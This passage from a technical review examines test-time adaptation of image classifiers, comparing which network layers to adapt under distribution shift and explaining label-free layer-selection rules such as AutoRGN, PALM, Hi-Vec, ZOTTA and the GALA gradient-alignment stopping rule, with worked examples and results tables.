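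The highest of several measured scores also tends to overstate the true value behind it. Suppose adapting any of the four blocks gave the same true accuracy of 55%, but individual runs varied with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the four would score about 58% on average and the worst about 52%, which would look like a 6-point effect of layer choice even though there was none.

Random variation would need a standard deviation of about 10 points to produce the whole gap in the table. Sahoo and colleagues mostly report much smaller variation elsewhere. With all layers adapting by SHOT, average accuracy on TerraIncognita varied by 1.3 points across three random seeds, but with pseudo-labels it varied by 9.7. The block study used a single seed, so chance may account for much of the gap on some of those shifts.

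The choice of shifts also makes the effect look larger. Sahoo and colleagues picked these six because single blocks had particularly strong effects on them, whether good or bad. None of the four Office-Home shifts met that condition. The average difference between blocks over all sixteen shifts must therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

The results for the six shifts don't include the frozen model, but its average accuracies on the full datasets allow a rough estimate. They are 81.0% on PACS, 75.1% on VLCS and 40.8% on TerraIncognita, which gives about 60% when weighted by the number of shifts chosen from each dataset. The same calculation for adapting all layers gives about 56%, compared with the measured 53.6%, so the six shifts are probably a little harder than average and the frozen model's true score may be closer to 58%.

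If this estimate is right, adapting all blocks or a random one was worse than not adapting, and adapting only the best block gained perhaps 4 to 6 points. It beat adapting all blocks by more than 10 points, so about half of that advantage comes from avoiding the damage that adapting all blocks causes.

### A ranking that carried over to new corruptions

In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference between adapting selected layers and adapting all of them. They designed their method for microcontrollers, small chips that run networks mostly with integer arithmetic. To save computation, developers merge each batch normalization layer into the preceding convolution, a layer that slides small filters over the image. The merged network no longer stores μ and σ separately, so adaptation can't simply replace them.

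FORGE gets around this by correcting the output of the merged layer. On clean training data, the output of a channel has a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ|, the offset and scale that batch normalization had learned. FORGE stores these two numbers and keeps running estimates μ̄ and σ̄ of the channel's mean and standard deviation on the test data. It then computes

x̂ = |γ|·(x − μ̄)/σ̄ + β.

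If β is 1, |γ| is 2, and a corruption has changed the channel's mean to 4 and its standard deviation to 1, the method maps an output of 5 to 2·(5 − 4)/1 + 1 = 3. It uses no loss function or gradient steps.

The ResNet-20 in Rehan and colleagues' main experiments has 21 places where FORGE can make this correction. Correcting just one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.4 to 17 points. They ranked the layers on one group of corruptions and tested the ranking on a different group. Five of the six most important layers were the same in both.

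On the unseen corruptions, correcting all 21 layers raised accuracy by 18.4 points. Correcting only the top three achieved 93% of that gain, and correcting the top eight raised accuracy by 19.6 points. Some of the other 13 layers therefore did slight harm, though far less than the worst block in the DomainBed study. The three-layer result may matter more for a microcontroller, because correcting only three layers reduces the extra memory from 12.2 to 1.8 kilobytes.

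This is stronger evidence for advance selection than the hindsight choice of a block, because the ranking didn't use the test corruptions. A developer can artificially corrupt labeled training images, rank the layers once, and ship the result. However, Rehan and colleagues chose the number eight because accuracy on the test corruptions peaked there, so the 1.2-point advantage over correcting all layers partly reflects hindsight. All the corruptions came from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for a change from photos to sketches.

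### Shallow layers and all layers

Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison in *POEM*, which is unrelated to the entropy-matching method of the same name. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, using four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and updated either all the normalization layers or only the shallow ones, those nearer the input.

| Network and corruption | Frozen | Shallow layers | All layers |
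|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 2.9% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, defocus blur | 17.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50, snow | 16.6% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-50, low contrast | 5.3% | 28.0% | 26.8% |
| ViT, Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| ViT, defocus blur | 31.4% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| ViT, snow | 24.4% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ViT, low contrast | 48.9% | 66.3% | 66.4% |

Adapting only the shallow layers worked as well as adapting all of them, which fits the surgical fine-tuning result for corrupted images. But it wasn't any safer. On snow, the ViT's accuracy fell to less than half the frozen model's whether all the layers adapted or only the shallow ones.

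The ResNet-50 results may also be close because much of Tent's gain comes from the recomputed batch statistics, as it did on CIFAR-10-C. If so, the comparison concerns only the smaller part of the gain that comes from learning.

Yi and colleagues still adapt the deeper layers, but only in a copy. Their method copies the deeper part of the network, adapts the copy while the original stays fixed, and averages their predictions. With Tent on the same four corruptions, copying only the last stage of the ResNet-50 raised average accuracy from 32.4% to 36.2%. Copying the last two stages gave 35.4%, and copying the last three gave 35.2%.

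Most of the improvement came from low-contrast images, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 35.6%. This suggests that deep layers can contribute something useful, but the experiment also introduced averaging with the frozen branch, which may account for some of the benefit regardless of which layers adapt.

### When adapting all layers works best

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) adapt CLIP's image encoder to corrupted images by changing its layer normalization parameters. They report that updating all the layer normalization layers worked best among the choices they tried.

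Their loss differs from the ones used in the other studies. Bao and colleagues noticed that corruption pushes the embeddings of all images closer together, so the classes become harder to separate. On CIFAR-100-C, they compared 76 conditions, made up of clean images and every combination of 15 corruptions and five severities. The spread between the true classes' average embeddings had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Mint can't measure this spread without labels, so it maximizes a version based on pseudo-labels,

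V = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z_c − z‖²,

where z_c is the average embedding of the images that the model assigns to class c, z is the average over all images, and C is the number of classes. On ImageNet-C, Mint raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.6% to 47.0%.

Bao and colleagues also analyze the loss mathematically in a simplified two-class model. They show that one adaptation step reduces the weight of features that carry the corruption and, if the predictions are reasonably accurate, increases the weight of features that identify the class. But the analysis covers only a single normalization layer just before the final embedding, so it can't explain why adapting all the normalization layers worked best.

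A more likely reason is that Mint doesn't let weight changes build up. It averages the gradients from all the batches so far and takes one step from the source weights in that direction. After predicting the batch, it restores the source weights and clears the optimizer's memory. Mint uses Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. On the first step after its memory has been cleared, Adam changes a parameter with average gradient g by

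η·g/√(g²) = ±η,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η was 0.007 for the smaller models and 0.015 for the largest. No adapted parameter can therefore be further than this from its source value, however long the stream lasts. The averaged gradient may still point in a wrong direction, but an unsuitable layer has much less opportunity to do damage than one that changes a little more with every batch.

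### Architecture, shift or loss?

Of these experiments, only the DomainBed study varies the shift and the loss separately while keeping the network the same. The best block changed when either one varied, so neither factor alone can explain the pattern. The evidence is stronger for the kind of shift, because the best block differed between shifts with strong effects, whereas two of the six changes between losses came from Office-Home, where the effects were weak.

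The kind of shift may also explain why the FORGE ranking was so stable. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C look different, but they are all input-level shifts, and surgical fine-tuning found that adapting the first layers works best for those. Drawings differ from photos in several ways at once, and the wildlife cameras differ in lighting, scenery and the mix of animals. For these shifts, several parts of the network may need to change, and the most important part may vary between domains.

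Architecture is a weaker explanation. Yi and colleagues tested two networks with very different designs, and in both, adapting only the shallow layers worked about as well as adapting all of them. Mint may work better when all layers adapt because it uses a transformer, but it also has a different loss and starts each batch from the source weights, so the result can't be attributed to the architecture.

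The parameters each method can change could matter more than any of these. Sahoo and colleagues define their updates over all the parameters of a layer, and the changes build up through the stream. Tent and Mint change only normalization parameters, a tiny share of the network, and FORGE makes a correction that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. The choice of layers had the largest effect where the model was most free to train on its own wrong predictions. Testing this explanation would require adapting the same network to the same shifts twice, once updating full blocks and once updating only their normalization parameters.

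On the six DomainBed shifts, a method for selecting which block to adapt would have to be fairly reliable to be worth using. Suppose it always picks either the best or the worst block, and picks the best with probability p. Its expected accuracy in percent is then 64.1p + 43.5(1 − p), which matches adapting all blocks when p is about 0.49. To match a frozen model with an accuracy of 58% to 60%, it would have to pick the best block 70% to 80% of the time.

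## How can suitable layers be found without labels?

A method that selects layers at test time is limited to what it can compute from the model and unlabeled images, such as gradients, weights and internal features. None of these measures accuracy directly, so each method computes a score from one of them and assumes that the score indicates which layers should adapt.

The methods also use their scores in different ways. Some choose layers before the stream starts and adapt the same ones throughout. Others choose again for every batch, which lets them respond to a new shift but also exposes them to noise. Others adapt every layer but give each its own learning rate, so some layers change quickly and others hardly at all.

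### Choosing early layers in advance

Lee and colleagues also tested fixed choices of layers without labels in their work on surgical fine-tuning. They used MEMO, which makes several altered copies of an image and minimizes the entropy of the average prediction across them. One version restored the source weights after every image, and the other kept the changes. The accuracies are averages over 10 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and 14 from ImageNet-C. "Early blocks" means the first two blocks on CIFAR-10-C and the first block on ImageNet-C.

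| What adapts | CIFAR-10-C, weights restored | CIFAR-10-C, changes kept | ImageNet-C, weights restored | ImageNet-C, changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All layers | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Early blocks | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Adapting all layers worked best when the model was reset to its source weights after each image. When updates carried over from one image to the next, adapting all layers ruined the ImageNet-C model, while adapting only the first block gained 2.5 points. The main advantage of adapting early layers was therefore stability over a stream of images. Adapting the last layer had almost no effect with or without resets.

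Lee and colleagues knew that all these shifts were image corruptions, for which adapting early layers works well. A system that faces an unknown shift needs a way to score the layers itself.

### Gradient size relative to weights and noise

Lee and colleagues proposed two scores for fine-tuning with labels. AutoRGN uses the relative gradient norm,

RGN = ‖g‖/‖θ‖,

where g is the gradient for a layer and θ its parameters. Dividing by the size of the weights makes layers easier to compare, since a gradient of 0.1 is large for weights with a norm of 1 and tiny for weights with a norm of 100. At each epoch, AutoRGN scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the base learning rate by them. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a layer with a large gradient may carry more information about the new task.

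AutoSNR measures how much the gradients from different inputs agree:

SNR = average over a layer's parameters of (ḡ_k²/s_k²),

where ḡ_k is the average gradient for parameter k and s_k² its variance across inputs. Apart from the batch size, this is the ratio that Mahsereci and colleagues used for early stopping. AutoSNR freezes every layer whose score falls below a threshold, which the developer has to tune.

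Across seven datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 79.8% accuracy, AutoRGN 80.7% and AutoSNR 69.1%. Fine-tuning each block separately and picking the best on labeled validation data gave 82.7%, so AutoRGN achieved about 30% of that search's gain over full fine-tuning. AutoRGN needed only one training run and no extra settings, while the search needed a run for every block. AutoSNR's low average comes mostly from a dataset with reversed class labels, where it scored 17.3% and full fine-tuning scored 85.9%. On the other six datasets, it averaged about a point below full fine-tuning.

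In another test, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block of a network. AutoRGN gave that block higher learning rates than the others. When the noise was in the first block, AutoRGN restored accuracy to 92.0%, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning.

All these tests used true labels, so a large gradient meant that changing the layer could reduce errors. With entropy as the loss, a large gradient only means that changing the layer could make the model more confident. AutoSNR has a similar problem, because consistent mistakes also produce gradients that agree, as in the earlier example of nine images labeled "dog".

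### Fisher information as a learning rate

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Auto-Weighting for Non-Stationary Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a graded rule for unlabeled streams. For each batch, it calculates how strongly each layer affects the log-probability of the model's predicted class, and adds the result to a running total:

F_l ← F_l + average of ‖∇_l log p_ŷ(x)‖²,

where ∇_l is the gradient with respect to the parameters of layer l. The total is the trace of the layer's accumulated Fisher information matrix. The rule takes its square root, w_l = √F_l, and sets the layer's learning rate to

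η_l = η·((w_l − w_min)/(w_max − w_min))^τ.

The layer with the highest score gets the full base rate η, and the layer with the lowest gets zero. If three layers have scores of 2, 5 and 10 and τ is 1, their rates are 0, 0.375η and η. Lowering τ to 0.6 raises the middle layer's rate to about 0.56η and leaves the other two unchanged.

EATA computes Fisher information on source images and uses it to limit changes to important parameters, whereas auto-weighting computes it on test images and changes the most important layers fastest. Niu and colleagues describe the same difference between FIESTA, which uses Fisher information to find parameters that need to adapt, and PSMT, which uses it to find parameters to preserve. The same layer could rank high on both source and test images, so EATA could restrain a layer that auto-weighting would change quickly.

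The running total responds slowly to change. After 100 batches that each add 1 to a layer's total, its score is 10. A batch that then adds 5 raises the score only to about 10.2, so a new shift late in a stream has little effect on the learning rates.

Park and colleagues found that the rates were concentrated in the early layers under defocus blur but spread more evenly under noise. The method needs about four times as much computation as Tent, but less than an eighth as much as CoTTA.

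### Uncertainty and sensitivity in PALM

Maharana, Zhang and Guo (2024) designed *PALM* to avoid the running total and the dependence on pseudo-labels. It chooses layers for each batch, then sets a learning rate for every parameter in them.

To choose the layers, PALM compares the model's prediction with a uniform one, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. It divides the class scores by a large temperature T, which flattens the probabilities p_c, and uses the gradient of

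L = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c.

This loss is lowest when the prediction is uniform. Its gradient with respect to the score of class c is (p_c − 1/C)/T, which is close to zero when the model is uncertain and larger when it is confident. PALM adapts the layers whose summed absolute gradients are below a threshold and freezes the rest. Maharana and colleagues reason that a small gradient means the model is uncertain and needs more adaptation.

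This explains why a whole model might need to adapt, but not why only some of its layers should. All layers receive the same signal from the output. Their gradients differ because some layers influence the class scores more strongly and some have more parameters to add up. A layer may therefore pass the threshold just because it has few parameters.

For each parameter j in the chosen layers, PALM then estimates how much L would change if the parameter were zero:

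S_j = |θ_j·g_j|.

It keeps a moving average, Ŝ_j ← αS_j + (1 − α)Ŝ_j, and sets the learning rate to

η_j = η·|S_j − Ŝ_j|/Ŝ_j.

Suppose a parameter's average sensitivity was 0.2, its new sensitivity is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The average moves to 0.4, and the parameter gets half the base learning rate. If its sensitivity had stayed at 0.2, its rate would be almost zero. PALM therefore makes its largest updates when sensitivity changes, as it might at the start of a new corruption, and slows down when conditions are steady.

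On average, PALM adapted 4% of the parameters on CIFAR-10-C, 7% on CIFAR-100-C and 17% on ImageNet-C. With this selection, it took 0.80 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10-C, slightly more than the 0.73 seconds for auto-weighting. Adapting only the first block took 0.45 seconds.

### How much comes from the layer scores?

Both auto-weighting and PALM add a consistency loss, which trains the model to give an altered copy of an image the same prediction as the original. Their authors also report results without it, which helps to show how much the layer scores contribute. These are error rates over all 15 corruptions in sequence at the highest severity:

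| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-adaptation baseline | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.0% |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| First block only | 18.6% | 32.0% | 65.5% |
| AutoRGN | 18.1% | 33.2% | 62.2% |
| Auto-weighting, no consistency loss | 17.2% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Auto-weighting | 15.7% | 30.9% | 60.1% |
| PALM, no consistency loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 63.9% |
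| PALM | 15.5% | 30.1% | 60.1% |

Tent failed on CIFAR-100-C, and all the layer-based methods had much lower error rates. But always adapting the first block achieved most of that improvement without scoring the layers. Without the consistency loss, auto-weighting beat Tent by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and PALM was 1.3 points worse than Tent, so their advantage on that dataset depended on this loss.

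AutoRGN did about as well as auto-weighting on ImageNet-C when auto-weighting used only an entropy loss. If the AutoRGN runs also used only an entropy loss, as Tent does, much of the gap between AutoRGN and the full auto-weighting method comes from the difference in losses.

PALM's lead over auto-weighting is also uncertain. When Maharana and colleagues reran auto-weighting with its official code, they got errors of 17.2% and 31.7% on the two CIFAR datasets and 61.0% on ImageNet-C, up to 1.5 points higher than Park and colleagues reported. Against the original figures in the table, PALM leads by 0.2 and 0.8 points on the CIFAR datasets and ties on ImageNet-C.

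Maharana and colleagues also replaced PALM's uniform target with pseudo-labels, and the errors rose to 17.9%, 33.8% and 68.6%. They conclude that pseudo-labels give unreliable scores. However, the two losses produce gradients of very different sizes, partly because PALM uses temperatures between 50 and 1,000. If the threshold for choosing layers stayed the same, the pseudo-label version may have adapted too many or too few.

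These methods run without labels, but their results depend heavily on their settings. For auto-weighting, changing τ from 1 to 0.6 raised the error from 15.7% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 60.1% to 77.3% on ImageNet-C, but 0.6 was the best value tested on CIFAR-100-C. PALM also uses a different threshold and temperature for each dataset. A developer who faces a new kind of shift has no labeled test data for choosing these values.

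### The smallest gradient in Hi-Vec

*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hi-Vec, which chooses between several output layers for the same encoder. Hi-Vec trains these layers together on the source data. The smallest uses the first 8 encoder features, the next uses the first 16, and so on up to the full set (512 for a ResNet-18). The extra layers add about 5% to the number of parameters. Hi-Vec also requires retraining the source model, so it can't start from just any trained classifier.

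For each test batch, Hi-Vec computes the entropy gradient for every output layer and selects

l* = the layer with the smallest ‖∇_l H‖.

The selected layer makes the prediction and adapts together with the encoder. Ambekar and colleagues argue that a layer with a small gradient already fits the new data and needs only minor changes. Hi-Vec then merges some of the updated weights into similar output layers. It skips adaptation when the output layers disagree too much, which may mean the batch contains images outside the known classes.

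The trouble with this score is that an entropy gradient can be small for more than one reason. With two classes and one logit z, the gradient norm for an output layer is

‖x‖·|z|·p(1 − p),

where x is the list of features it reads. If ‖x‖ is 1, a layer that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 scores about 0.045, while one that gives it 0.52 scores about 0.020. The rule would pick the second layer, which is almost undecided. Smaller output layers also read fewer features, so they tend to have a smaller ‖x‖ and may win for that reason alone.

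Ambekar and colleagues tested Hi-Vec on CIFAR-10-C with 20% of the images replaced by noise. STAMP, an existing adaptation method, was 77.9% accurate on its own. Adding Hi-Vec's layer selection raised accuracy to 81.2%, merging weights raised it to 82.4%, and skipping batches raised it to 83.6%. The first gain of 3.3 points includes the effect of the new source training, and the breakdown has no run that adapts a fixed or randomly chosen output layer, so it doesn't show whether picking the layer with the smallest gradient was a good choice.

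Part of Hi-Vec's benefit may come from choosing which layer makes the prediction. When Ambekar and colleagues combined Hi-Vec with LAME, which corrects a model's outputs without changing its weights, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.7%. No layer adapted in that experiment, so the improvement must have come from the retrained model, the choice of output layer or the decision to skip some corrections.

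On CIFAR-10-C without added outliers, Hi-Vec improved Tent by 0.7 points, SAR by 5.2 and STAMP by 2.3. It raised Tent's running time from 31 seconds to 85 but barely changed STAMP's, which was already nearly 12 minutes.

### Features that reveal the shift

ZOTTA scores layers by their features instead of their gradients. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, designed it for devices that can't run backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients. It estimates each gradient by changing the weights slightly in a random direction u and measuring the loss on either side:

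ĝ = u·(L(θ + cu) − L(θ − cu))/(2c),

where c is a small number. By default, it averages five such estimates, which takes ten passes through the network. The estimates get noisier as the number of adapted parameters grows, so adapting fewer layers has a direct benefit.

To choose them, ZOTTA takes 64 source images and 64 shifted ones. At each layer, it sorts their features into two clusters without using the domain labels, then calculates

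purity = (images that belong to the majority domain of their cluster)/(all images).

If one cluster contains 50 source and 14 shifted images and the other contains 14 source and 50 shifted images, the purity is 100/128, or about 0.78. A purity near 0.5 means the layer represents both domains in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues reason that such a layer needs little correction, so they adapt only layers with a purity of at least 0.6.

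In a ViT, purity was high in the early layers and fell to about 0.5 in the deeper ones. Adapting layers 3 to 5 worked better than adapting all layers, and adapting layers 6 to 8 worked worse. But adapting the very first layer noticeably lowered accuracy, even though the early layers had high purity. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow the earliest layers to stay frozen, so purity alone doesn't determine which layers are adapted.

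Zhang and colleagues compared purity with four other rules for a ViT on ImageNet-C: adapting everything, or adapting only the layers with the largest weights, the largest gradients, or the normalization parameters that most influenced the output. The last three rules each selected three layers, as ZOTTA did. Purity gave the highest accuracy and the fastest improvement. This is evidence against choosing the layers with the largest absolute gradients, at least with ZOTTA's noisy estimates, but they didn't test AutoRGN's relative gradient or a smallest-gradient rule.

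ZOTTA reached 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, versus 55.5% for the frozen ViT and 66.5% for EATA. It used 825 megabytes of memory, about a sixth of EATA's 5,175, but took 559 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 128 seconds for EATA. Much of its accuracy comes from a loss that brings the mean and spread of the network's features closer to their source values; with entropy alone, it reached only 60.6%.

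The main experiments fixed the choice of layers before adaptation, using images with speckle noise to represent the shifted domain. The same layers worked on the 15 other corruptions, which is evidence that the choice can carry over between similar shifts. But high purity only shows that a layer responds differently to the two domains. If the shift is from photos to sketches, some of that difference may help the model recognize objects, and removing it could make recognition worse.

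Choosing early layers also saves little computation in methods that use backpropagation, because the gradient must pass through all the later layers to reach them. Yi and colleagues note that freezing the higher normalization layers doesn't save much processing time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adapting only the last two blocks cut EATA's running time from 128 to 73 seconds but lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 59.4%.

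### Should a large gradient count for or against a layer?

The methods disagree about which scores should lead to adaptation:

| Method | Score | Layers it favors | How it uses the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRGN | Gradient norm relative to weight norm | High score | Graded learning rate |
| AutoSNR | Agreement between gradients | High score | Repeated choice with a threshold |
| Auto-weighting | Accumulated squared gradients | High score | Graded learning rate |
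| PALM | Gradient of the uniform-target loss | Low score | Choice per batch, then graded rates |
| Hi-Vec | Entropy gradient | Low score | Choice per batch |
| ZOTTA | Separation of source and shifted features | High score | Fixed choice |

PALM and Hi-Vec both favor layers with small gradients, but PALM treats a small gradient as a sign that a layer needs more adaptation, and Hi-Vec as a sign that it needs very little. Their losses differ, so both could be right in their own setting. Hi-Vec also chooses one of several alternative output layers to make the prediction, whereas AutoRGN distributes learning among layers that all take part in the same prediction.

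The conflict becomes direct if someone applies both rules to the layers of one network. Suppose the entropy gradients and weights of a two-layer network have these norms:

| Layer | Gradient norm | Weight norm | Relative gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

AutoRGN gives layer A the higher learning rate because its relative gradient is 20 times as large as layer B's, whereas the smallest-gradient rule selects layer B. If A had a weight norm of 40 and B a weight norm of 1, their relative gradients would be 0.01 and 0.10, and both rules would favor B.

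Neither norm shows which layer would improve accuracy. Let g_l be the entropy gradient for a layer and h_l the gradient that the true labels would give. A small step against g_l changes the true loss by about

−η·‖g_l‖·‖h_l‖·cos(g_l, h_l).

The entropy step lowers the true loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative, and a larger gradient makes either effect larger. Suppose ‖h_l‖ is 1 for both layers and the cosine is 0.5 for B. Adapting B then lowers the true loss by 0.05η. Adapting A lowers it by 0.08η if A's cosine is 0.2, but raises it by 0.08η if A's cosine is −0.2. AutoRGN makes the better choice when A's cosine is 0.2, and the smallest-gradient rule does when it is −0.2, although the scores are the same in both cases.

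Researchers could test this on a benchmark by using the withheld labels to calculate the cosines. They could also adapt A and B separately from the same starting weights, measure accuracy on labeled images, and count how often each rule picks the better layer. The test would need to cover many shifts and run beyond the first few steps, since adapting a layer may improve accuracy at first and reduce it later.

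Whether a layer is suitable also depends on the source of the gradient. When Huzaifa and colleagues had one true label for a batch, using it to update only the final classifier was the most stable option across their networks and datasets. Adapting only the last layer with MEMO, which uses no labels, brought almost no benefit. Adapting a layer helps only if the loss pushes it in a useful direction, and a gradient norm contains no information about direction. The gradient-alignment rule examined next does use direction, but because the true gradient isn't available, it compares a proposed update with the layer's own earlier movement.

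## How does the layer-by-layer stopping rule work?

In April 2024, Sahoo and colleagues proposed a rule that decides at every adaptation step whether to update each layer. They called it LEAST, for layerwise early stopping, and renamed it GALA, for Gradient-Aligned Layer Adaptation, before its publication at the AAAI conference in 2025. The rule compares each proposed update with the direction the layer has already moved and skips the update if the two differ too much. It works with any loss that produces a gradient step, and Sahoo and colleagues used it with pseudo-labels and SHOT.

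### A mask over layers and steps

In ordinary adaptation, layer l moves by u_(i,l) at step i. GALA multiplies this update by a mask value:

θ_(i,l) = θ_(i−1,l) + m_(i,l)·u_(i,l), where m_(i,l) is 0 or 1.

A "layer" here can be a single layer or a whole block. Many of the strategies described so far correspond to a simple pattern of zeros and ones:

| Strategy | Mask values |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 for every layer at every step |
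| Full adaptation | 1 for every layer at every step |
| Fixed choice of layers | Always 1 for the chosen layers, always 0 for the others |
| Skipping unreliable samples | At each step, 1 for all layers or 0 for all layers |
| Stopping the whole model | 1 for all layers up to some step, then 0 for all layers |
| GALA | Any pattern |

The mask matches sample filtering exactly only when each step uses one image, because EATA and similar methods drop individual images from a larger batch. Graded learning rates, such as AutoRGN's, would need mask values between 0 and 1. Weight resets don't fit this framework, since a mask can withhold an update but can't undo an earlier one. The mask also has no effect on batch statistics, so if a model recomputes μ and σ on every batch, they change with the data even when every mask value is 0.

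A network with four blocks has 80 mask values over 20 steps, which allows about 10²⁴ patterns. Nobody could try them all, even with labels, so GALA needs a rule that sets each value from information available at that step.

A layer that GALA stops can start again at the next step, because the rule sets a new mask value each time, whereas ordinary early stopping ends training for good. While a layer's weights are frozen, its proposed updates may still change direction, since the images change and earlier layers may keep adapting. Because any stopped layer can restart, GALA has to compute a gradient for every layer at every step, including the layers it then leaves unchanged.

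### The score

GALA first works out how far the layer has moved. The total displacement before step i is the sum of all the updates that the rule has applied to the layer, which equals the difference between its current and its original weights:

TD_(i−1,l) = Σ_(j<i) m_(j,l)·u_(j,l) = θ_(i−1,l) − θ_(0,l).

If the layer also took the new update u, its displacement would become u + TD. This vector has the same direction as the average of all the applied updates and the new one, since dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't turn it. The score is the cosine of the angle α between the new update and this average direction:

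cos(α) = u·(u + TD) / (‖u‖·‖u + TD‖).

The mask value is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold λ and 0 otherwise. Sahoo and colleagues set λ to 0.75, so an update passes if α is less than about 41°.

The score compares u with TD and u combined, rather than with TD alone, because TD is zero at the first step and has no direction. With TD = 0, the score is u·u/‖u‖², which is 1 for any update, so the first update always passes, however bad it is.

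The calculation is easy to follow for a layer with only two weights:

| Displacement so far | Proposed update | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8/3.69 ≈ 0.76 | Apply |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32 | Block |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/1.12 ≈ 0.89 | Apply |

In the last two cases, the update (0, 1) is perpendicular to the earlier movement. GALA blocks it when the layer has moved 3 units but applies it when the layer has moved only half a unit.

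The next table follows one layer through four steps. It assumes that every update above the threshold goes through.

| Step | Displacement before | Proposed update | Score | Displacement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.95 | (1.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.6) | (0, −1) | 0.22 | (1.8, 0.6) |
| 4 | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.92 | (2.4, 1.4) |

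The layer stops at step 3 and resumes at step 4. The blocked update doesn't enter the displacement, so it doesn't affect later scores.

### How the distance already moved changes the score

Let T be the length of the displacement, u the length of the update and β the angle between them. Expanding the products in the formula gives

cos(α) = (u + T cos β) / √(T² + 2Tu cos β + u²).

For a perpendicular update, cos β is 0 and the score is u/√(T² + u²). This exceeds 0.75 only while T is less than about 0.88u, so a layer that has moved further than that rejects every perpendicular update. The same formula gives the largest angle β that the rule tolerates at other distances:

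| Displacement, relative to the update's length | Largest angle that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any angle |
| 1 | 83° |
| 3 | 54° |
| 10 | 45° |
| Very large | 41° |

When the displacement is shorter than about 0.66 times the length of the update, every update passes, even one that points in the opposite direction to the displacement. With TD = (0.5, 0) and u = (−1, 0), the new displacement would be (−0.5, 0), which has the same direction as u, so the score is 1, the maximum. With TD = (3, 0), the same update scores −1. The rule therefore barely restricts a layer that has hardly moved.

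Sahoo and colleagues see this as a balance between the size of an update and its direction. Suppose two layers have moved the same distance, and the proposed update for layer A has length 0.5 at 30° to its displacement, while the one for layer B has length 2 at 60°. If both layers have moved 10 units, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.63, so A ranks higher because its update is better aligned. If both have moved 0.2 units, A scores 0.989 and B scores 0.997, so B ranks higher because its update is larger, despite the worse alignment. Sahoo and colleagues compare the 10-unit case to exploiting a known direction and the 0.2-unit case to exploring new ones, and they expect the former to be more common.

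The score also becomes harder to pass as a layer takes more steps. Suppose the layer has already taken k updates of equal length, and any two updates, including the new one, have a cosine of c. The score is then

√((1 + kc)/(k + 1)).

The second update is applonly if its c is more than 0.125, the third if it is more than 0.34 and the twentieth if it is more than 0.54. In a layer with many weights, unrelated updates have a c of about 0, so the second one scores 0.71 and the layer stops. The rule is meant to respond this way to noisy gradients. By the argument behind the stopping rules of Mahsereci and colleagues, such gradients suggest that a layer is close to a minimum of the loss. Their rule measures the scatter of gradients within one batch, whereas GALA compares updates from different steps and so can work with one image at a time.

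This response to noise is weaker in small layers and may also be weaker with the Adam optimizer. In a layer with only 100 weights, about one in ten pairs of random updates has a cosine above 0.125, so small layers can pass more easily than large ones. Sahoo and colleagues use Adam for their continual tests. It bases each step on a running average of recent gradients, and with its usual settings, 90% of that average carries over to the next step. Once the average has built up, two consecutive steps have a cosine of about 0.9 even if the gradients are pure noise. If GALA computes its score from these steps, some of the agreement it measures comes from Adam rather than the images.

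### Moving the anchor

A layer that has moved far in one direction can become stuck. Suppose a model first adapts to fog, which moves a layer to TD = (3, 0), and the images then change to ones that require a move along (0, 1). That update scores 0.32, so the rule blocks it. This leaves the layer's displacement unchanged, so every later update along (0, 1) gets the same score and is blocked too.

Sahoo and colleagues solve this with an anchor, the reference point from which GALA measures displacement. The anchor starts at the source weights and moves to the layer's current weights every 20 steps:

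TD = current weights − anchor weights.

This anchor reset sets the displacement to zero without changing the model, so the next update scores 1 whatever its direction. In the example, the layer takes a step along (0, 1), and further steps in that direction also score 1.

Each time the anchor moves, every layer can take one step with no check on its direction, even if that step is harmful. On the CCC benchmark, with about 117,000 updates in a run, the anchor would move more than 5,800 times.

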